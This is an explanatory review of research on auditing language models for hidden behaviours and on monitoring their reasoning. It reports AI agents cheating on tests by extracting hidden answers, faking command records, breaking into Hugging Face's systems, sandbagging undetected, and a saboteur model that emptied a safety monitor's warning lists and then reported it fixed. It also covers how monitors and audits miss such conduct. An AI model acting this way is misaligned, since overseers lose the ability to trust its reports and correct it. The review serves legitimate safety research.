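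The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation and set its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each attempt it named ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one was right. It made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models in every set-up, for a total of 896 per set-up.

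With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box tools made no difference when the investigator had to write the inputs itself, but they became the best tools in the study when a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time:

| Black-box tool | What the audited model does | Success when the investigator writes the inputs | Success when a second model writes them |
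|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continues a piece of text outside any conversation | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling | Writes the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continues a response whose opening words someone else chose | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |

There were five white-box tools. Two steered the model's activations, towards honesty or towards confessing. The others were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network into the words they would predict. On average, they helped with only one of the four kinds of model:

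| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to admit it | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | No clear change (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Examples of what to avoid as well | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Transcripts | Examples of what to avoid as well | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

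### Why text completion did best

The best tool was text completion with a second model, but its lead comes entirely from models trained on documents. It succeeded on 86.6% of attempts when those models had learned by imitation not to confess, and on 82.6% when they had also seen examples to avoid. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on transcripts, no better than chat alone did on the easier half of those models.

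Sheshadri and colleagues point out that text completion suits the format these models were trained on. A model that has processed 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's faults may write another when asked to continue stray text. That is a legitimate way to find a planted behaviour, but a model that picks up a fault in ordinary training may never have seen a description of it. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to how often text completion would succeed on such a model.

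The hardest models were trained on transcripts and also on examples of confessions to avoid. Average success on them was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which compares a trained model with a reference model to expose words that training has suppressed, found a similar divide on AuditBench. One of its methods greatly improved on earlier results for models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline for those trained on transcripts.

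### Why white-box tools helped so little

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. One reason is that the agent doesn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

Tools can also distract the agent. Petri, an automated auditing program, holds many test conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. An agent that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as one without them. It was better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but worse at finding those that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering models towards honesty misled the agent even more, because the steered models often admitted to faults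 they did not have. The agent's overall success rate with that tool was 22.3%.

Finally, the agent may see the evidence but not understand it. One planted behaviour was to write code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

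With black-box tools, success rose by 17 to 23 percentage points when a second model chose the inputs, even though the kind of access stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the agent was part of the problem. The white-box tools had no equivalent help. The sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and logit lens gave readings from 50 fixed, general prompts, although many of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts. Comparing the best black-box tools with the white-box tools therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of access from the effect of the help the agent received.

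The white-box average also combines very different results. On the easiest models, steering towards honesty scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. That is a useful improvement on the 40.2% for chat alone, but still far below the 86.6% for text completion.

Other details suggest the tools may do worse on new models. The researchers adjusted them using 12 of the 56 models, all from the half that had learned by imitation not to confess. One of those 12, a model sceptical of AI regulation, was also their main example of sparse autoencoders helping. The autoencoders raised the agent's score on that model from 1 out of 16 to 8, but activation oracles raised it to 14 and two black-box tools raised it to 15.

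Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might make better use of white-box evidence. But even these agents could not do so when a tool finds nothing relevant, and the gap does not explain those failures.

### Whether black-box access is enough

AuditBench seems to contradict an influential argument about what auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls for white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper points out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

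They argue that white-box methods could help rule out a fault, whereas black-box tests can only fail to find it. For example, an auditor might worry that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model wasn't adapting its answers. But a capable model will usually represent something the user has just said, so this test would rarely rule out the fault. One classifier's failure wouldn't be enough either, because a better one might succeed.

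Casper and colleagues drew on earlier research to argue about what access makes possible, while AuditBench measured what one agent achieved with a particular set of tools. None of those tools retrained the model, inspected its training data, or used gradients to search for inputs that would trigger the behaviour, all of which are part of the case for greater access. Casper and colleagues also accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

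The best tools in AuditBench count as black-box, but they needed more than an ordinary chat window. For text completion, for example, the auditor must send text without the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The agent found only about a third of the behaviours with chat-only access, which Sheshadri and colleagues compare to the access that most programming interfaces for language models provide. The results therefore support giving outside auditors more control over inputs, but provide little evidence about whether they should also receive the weights.

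*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, partly because it carries fewer risks than stronger access and shows how the system would behave in practice. It shows this only for the inputs an auditor tries, and the results are less reassuring if the model can detect a test, as in Santos-Grueiro's underdetermination argument.

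### Training a model to expose a tendency

Retraining is one of the techniques that Casper and colleagues want auditors to have. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used it to look for tendencies that ordinary prompts do not reveal. They train a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let training change only a small, random fraction p of the adjustable weights. They then compare the result with training all of those weights:

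$$R = \frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after training a fraction } p}{\text{strength of the behaviour after training all of them}}$$

A model that already has the tendency should need fewer changes to show it than a model without it, so its R should be higher.

To test the method, the researchers built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a fault, such as ignoring obvious dangers, that appeared only when its instructions said nobody would review its responses. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the faulty model from its partner. After the researchers trained 5% of the weights, the faulty model showed more of the fault in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen model. The training examples in that test were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them exactly.

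The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours. Developers usually train models not to recommend drugs, which might be why that behaviour was slow to appear. A test on Google's Gemma used more neutral behaviours for comparison. Gemma is known to express distress in long conversations. It learned to do so with 5% of the weights trained, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with references to birds.

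This evidence about a hidden tendency comes from observable behaviour, without interpreting activations. The method is seriously limited as an audit because the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it. Kane and colleagues also did not measure how often it would miss a fault or wrongly report one.

### Audits that can accuse an innocent model

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how often the agent finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model without one. An auditor needs to know both rates, as a polygraph examiner does.

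Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three had only harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives. The auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, mainly because the oddities made their outputs look suspicious. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

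Sheshadri and colleagues cite this game as one in which black-box access was insufficient, but the auditors had probes from the start and still lost. One probe correctly flagged an underperforming model, though the probes also responded to the harmless oddities. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model. Because it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming, it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it. A rival team made the game difficult by building the models to fool the auditors, and one team's results can't establish an error rate.

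Anthropic had a much better result in an easier auditing game with a commercial model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, then reported that the service was fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor with two hours to review the results identified all five variants correctly.

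The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of notes. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. As in AuditBench, the agent failed when summarising what it had seen, though here all the evidence was behavioural.

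Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result supports only the claim that Anthropic's audits can catch open sabotage. The game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because both innocent variants misbehaved more than the commercial version of Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs would have stood out clearly beside that version.

### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

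A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find, because concentrated training on one subject can leave clear traces in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much this depends on the training method, using 61 small models with harmless habits such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. AuditBench did not ensure that a behaviour was equally strong in each version of a model, which might explain some of the differences it found between training methods. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength closely in most cases and still found large differences between training methods in how well white-box tools could reveal the same habit.

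Developers usually train a model on many things at once. When the researchers imitated this by mixing the habit into the model's original training, the habit was often harder to detect than when they added it afterwards. It was generally much harder still to detect when they trained a different model to imitate the first one's responses and so pick up the habit. However, these models had only about a billion parameters, and which training method hid a habit best varied with the habit, the model and the tool.

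Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. In 19 models from the same collection, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage may therefore partly explain why a tool fails to reveal a planted behaviour, although a correlation across 19 models doesn't prove it.

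These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows their sizes for a typical commercial model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method to compare tools, describes it as unclear whether an advantage measured on planted behaviours would carry over to natural ones. Poor results may not carry over either. The logit lens was of little use on any kind of model in AuditBench, but it might do better on a model that nobody had altered for a test.

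## What reports on models in use show

In an auditing game, someone knows which models have the fault, but nobody knows this about a model that a company is about to release. If an audit of such a model finds no hidden aim, the model may not have one or the audit may have missed it. Most published results come from developers' system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. A card usually compares the new model with the company's older ones, which differ from it in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused a change in the results.

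Outside evaluators are more independent, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. They also have to interpret their results, even when they measure only a model's behaviour.

### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR defines a task's length as roughly the time a skilled person needs for it, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

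$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here t is the task's length, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To fit the curve, METR has to decide what counts as a success, and Sol made that difficult by cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. Its estimate of the time horizon depends on how it counts these attempts:

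| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is two out of five, or 40%, but only half the attempts remain. In Sol's case, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

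None of the three methods is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieves within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model passes by any means. METR also thinks its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

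METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The purely behavioural test therefore did not settle the main question, which the evaluators answered using their own judgement and the developer's data.

### Why the agents did it

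In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined, among other things, why they did it. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the program that scored them worked, and less to steal answers.

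The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another. They used other AI agents to do most of the reading. One analysis covered 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and tagged every reason each of them appeared to give:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
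| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts only weakly support ranking one motive above another. Nearly all the agents had both of the top two tags, and the second tag also covers agents that wanted the data for something other than a solution. METR also says it did not have time to inspect the tags carefully.

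Better evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret codes that served as answers to their tasks, so stolen answers would have added little. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Many were also convinced their task could not be solved as instructed, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30% to 40% of the tasks. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read transcripts, so submitting the codes would have earned full marks. The agents' conduct makes little sense unless they held this false belief.

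One agent that coordinated many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when a search found no connection. Smith and colleagues proposed a similar test for deception, in which a model acting for a purpose should stop once the action no longer serves that purpose. This is only one case, and the agent may have run out of budget, since its transcript ends soon afterwards.

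Many agents planned to falsify the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in manipulating their reasoning text, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on reasoning text may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading it, or that they may have got this idea from the paper describing the test.

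Counting stated intentions also requires a definition. METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates that used looser criteria and included some other forms of tampering were about 50%.

The judgement of motive is provisional, partly because the analysis agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them.

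In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of at least one command. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to find.

Most of the attacking agents used an internal research model that the investigators could not run, so they could not test whether it would act differently in other situations. Their account is reasonably good evidence of what the agents said they wanted, and it fits what the agents did. It does not explain what made the agents willing to break in. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. This investigation did not cover either question.

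### Whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test

Anthropic also publishes experiments on activations in some of its system cards, including the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers run these experiments mainly to find out whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. As in the blackmail experiment described earlier, they suppress the model's representation of being in a test and see whether it behaves worse.

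In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic applied the method to its automated behavioural audits and to tests of deception, sycophancy and biological knowledge. It also tried to estimate how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the representation modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially following harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model and helping users with harmful requests. It had little effect on the other evaluations.

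Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the ordinary tests suggest. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises a harmful request, in which case the check would also operate outside tests. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very difficult to find out which is right. One way would be to see whether the representation is also active when real users make harmful requests.

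The experiment may also have underestimated how much the model's behaviour depended on recognising tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that the method made the model say less often that it was being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If the model still recognised a test after the intervention, its behaviour doesn't show what it would have done without recognising the test.

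Counting a model's remarks about being tested is easier but can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6 in the automated audit. Anthropic attributed this mostly to the model refusing more requests and phrasing its refusals differently, and saw no large change in how it reasoned about tests. The increase therefore doesn't show that internal awareness of being tested had become much more common.

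In the system cards for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also describes monitoring activations for signs of concerning behaviour. It chooses features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and uses them to examine transcripts from training. Unlike behavioural tests, this monitoring could flag a response that looks harmless, but only if one of the chosen features is active. Doubts about the construct validity of probes also apply to these features.

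Anthropic's overall conclusions seem to depend much more on behaviour than on inferred internal states. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the automated behavioural audit the most comprehensive alignment test the company runs. The audit tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 scored better than any previous model. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which should make the audit more informative, but it acknowledges that the audit still has limits. One is that automated audits often use models from the same family to judge the transcripts, and those models may overlook the same things.

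Behaviour also prompted Anthropic's most recent change to its risk assessment. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and reported nothing newly concerning about Opus 5. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", even though that model had the best audit score.

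METR also evaluated before release whether Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research (METR, 2026). METR states that its summary does not assess alignment, so this evaluation was not an independent check of Anthropic's alignment results.

### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

Developers rely on reasoning text more than on activations because they can read it and because current models often need to write out complicated plans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January by an industry body that leading AI developers founded, makes four recommendations to keep it useful:

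- Developers should create standard tests of how well reasoning text reveals what a model is doing, and publish the results.
- They should avoid training reasoning text to "look nice" and train it only to produce better outputs and actions.
- They should prefer model designs that have to write out long chains of reasoning, until other methods can give similar insight into models that reason internally.
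- They should treat the ability to monitor reasoning as a safety feature when they choose training methods, data and designs.

The Forum also declines to recommend publishing models' reasoning text. It worries that publication would give companies another reason to train on the text, to make it look respectable to customers. Leaving the text unpublished makes it harder for outsiders to use as evidence, unless the developer gives them private access.

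Developers can depart from these recommendations quite easily. Two apply only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, process supervision, which rewards a model for good individual steps as well as a good final answer, may require training on the reasoning. The Forum says future research may show that this is the right approach even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. It also points out that monitoring will miss harm that takes little reasoning to cause.

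To keep reasoning text out of the reward, a developer has to remove it from the automated grader's input, as in the earlier experiments on output monitors. In its evaluation of Sol, METR lists OpenAI's practice of not training against reasoning text as one reason to think the company would catch serious misconduct. Sol's reasoning text did reveal cheating and attempts to conceal it.

### How Anthropic exposed reasoning to the reward by mistake

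Anthropic also had a practice of not training on reasoning text, which Anthropic mentions in the list of changes to its card for Claude Opus 4.5. It did not always succeed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the cases that Anthropic has disclosed:

| Models affected | Cause | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
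| Claude Opus 4 | Apparently, unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning text out of the reward | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error that went unnoticed for a long time | About 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview |

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's post quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic's own account, which says the exposure was confined to training tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and technology problems. The reader wondered whether the model could control its reasoning better on software engineering, where the error had not occurred, than on those tasks. That comparison would be useful because software engineering would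 be close to a control group, which reports on real models usually lack.

Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic could have found the larger error cheaply, by having someone read exactly what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen cases. With 8% of cases affected, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For the earlier error, which affected less than one case in 10,000, the chance would have been below 1%. Redwood Research suggests a more thorough test that could run at scale, in which a program changes only the reasoning text in a response and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process for catching most such faults would have taken one person a couple of weeks, though it admits to speculating about what went wrong inside the company.

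If a grader had access to a model's reasoning during training, that does not prove the training changed the reasoning. The text may not have affected the grader's scores, or the grader may have rewarded tidier reasoning without teaching the model to hide anything. Nobody has published a comparison between Mythos Preview and a copy trained without the error.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He guesses that technical errors are not the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer, where training can act on the reasoning, and they don't distinguish strongly between the answer and the space meant for reasoning. If he is right, preventing every technical error would still leave most of the problem.

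The accidents have had a limited effect on Anthropic's published risk assessments, because those assessments do not rely much on reasoning text. Redwood Research is more worried about the implications for more dangerous models. It also notes that developers may train a later model on an affected model's reasoning, which could pass on some of its habits. Outsiders know about the errors only because Anthropic disclosed them, so other companies' silence does not show that they have avoided similar mistakes.

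### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less informative

The reasoning text of OpenAI's models has become less useful to auditors despite the company's efforts to protect it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. The model's card, as quoted in The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

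OpenAI also told Astra to try to evade its monitors. Astra underperformed on evaluations without being detected, and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it asked the model to evade. However, Astra's reasoning also contained less incriminating information in the standard tests.

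The change makes one of OpenAI's most encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors flagged 80 cases. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors still caught 80% of cases, but also if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught only 40%. We therefore can't tell from the number of flags alone whether Astra behaved better or the monitors missed more.

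Some evidence supports the better explanation. OpenAI reports that Astra was also better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorisation, which an evaluator can often check from actions alone. However, a model may still behave differently in these tests if it recognises that it is being tested.

In its June evaluation, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because a company that noticed cheating and concealment would probably also notice something worse. METR warned that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound only up to a point, because if both more and less visible misconduct increase concern, an evaluator needs other evidence to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

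The cause of Astra's decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a new design in which the model does part of its reasoning outside natural language. That would go against the Frontier Model Forum's preference for designs that need written reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the first report of the design for causing undue alarm, and said that the company had limited the design's use. Astra also differs from Sol in its training data and in how OpenAI graded it during training. Showing how much the design contributed would require comparing models that differ only in design.

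OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment besides reading a model's reasoning. They could interpret the model's activations, but the Frontier Model Forum judged in January that methods for doing so did not yet provide as much insight as reasoning text.

### What outside auditors can examine

Three of the evaluations that METR carried out in 2026 gave it quite different kinds of access:

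| Evaluation | What METR could examine | What the developer could change in the published text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning text, through a programming interface | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face incident, August | Transcripts with raw reasoning, agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could remove information that was not public |
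| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, through a programming interface for ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version |

In these cases, only Anthropic reported on its models' activations, and METR did not list access to activations in any of the three evaluations. METR says that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any of its conclusions about Sol. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the August report, METR also admits that its decisions about drafting and redactions took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

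A law could give auditors access that does not depend on a company's goodwill. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

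Article 92 does not mention activations or weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them, but the Commission would have to request them, and a developer might dispute whether they were necessary. An evaluation through an ordinary programming interface would examine only behaviour, and source code alone would not show what a trained model computes.

Access to activations would not answer every question. METR says that checking whether models have merely learned to evade a company's monitors requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide. An auditor would want to know what the monitors flagged, how the developer responded, and whether the flags or the reasoning text ever affected the reward. The errors at Anthropic were in what the graders received, so an auditor with full access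 to the finished model's weights might never have found them.
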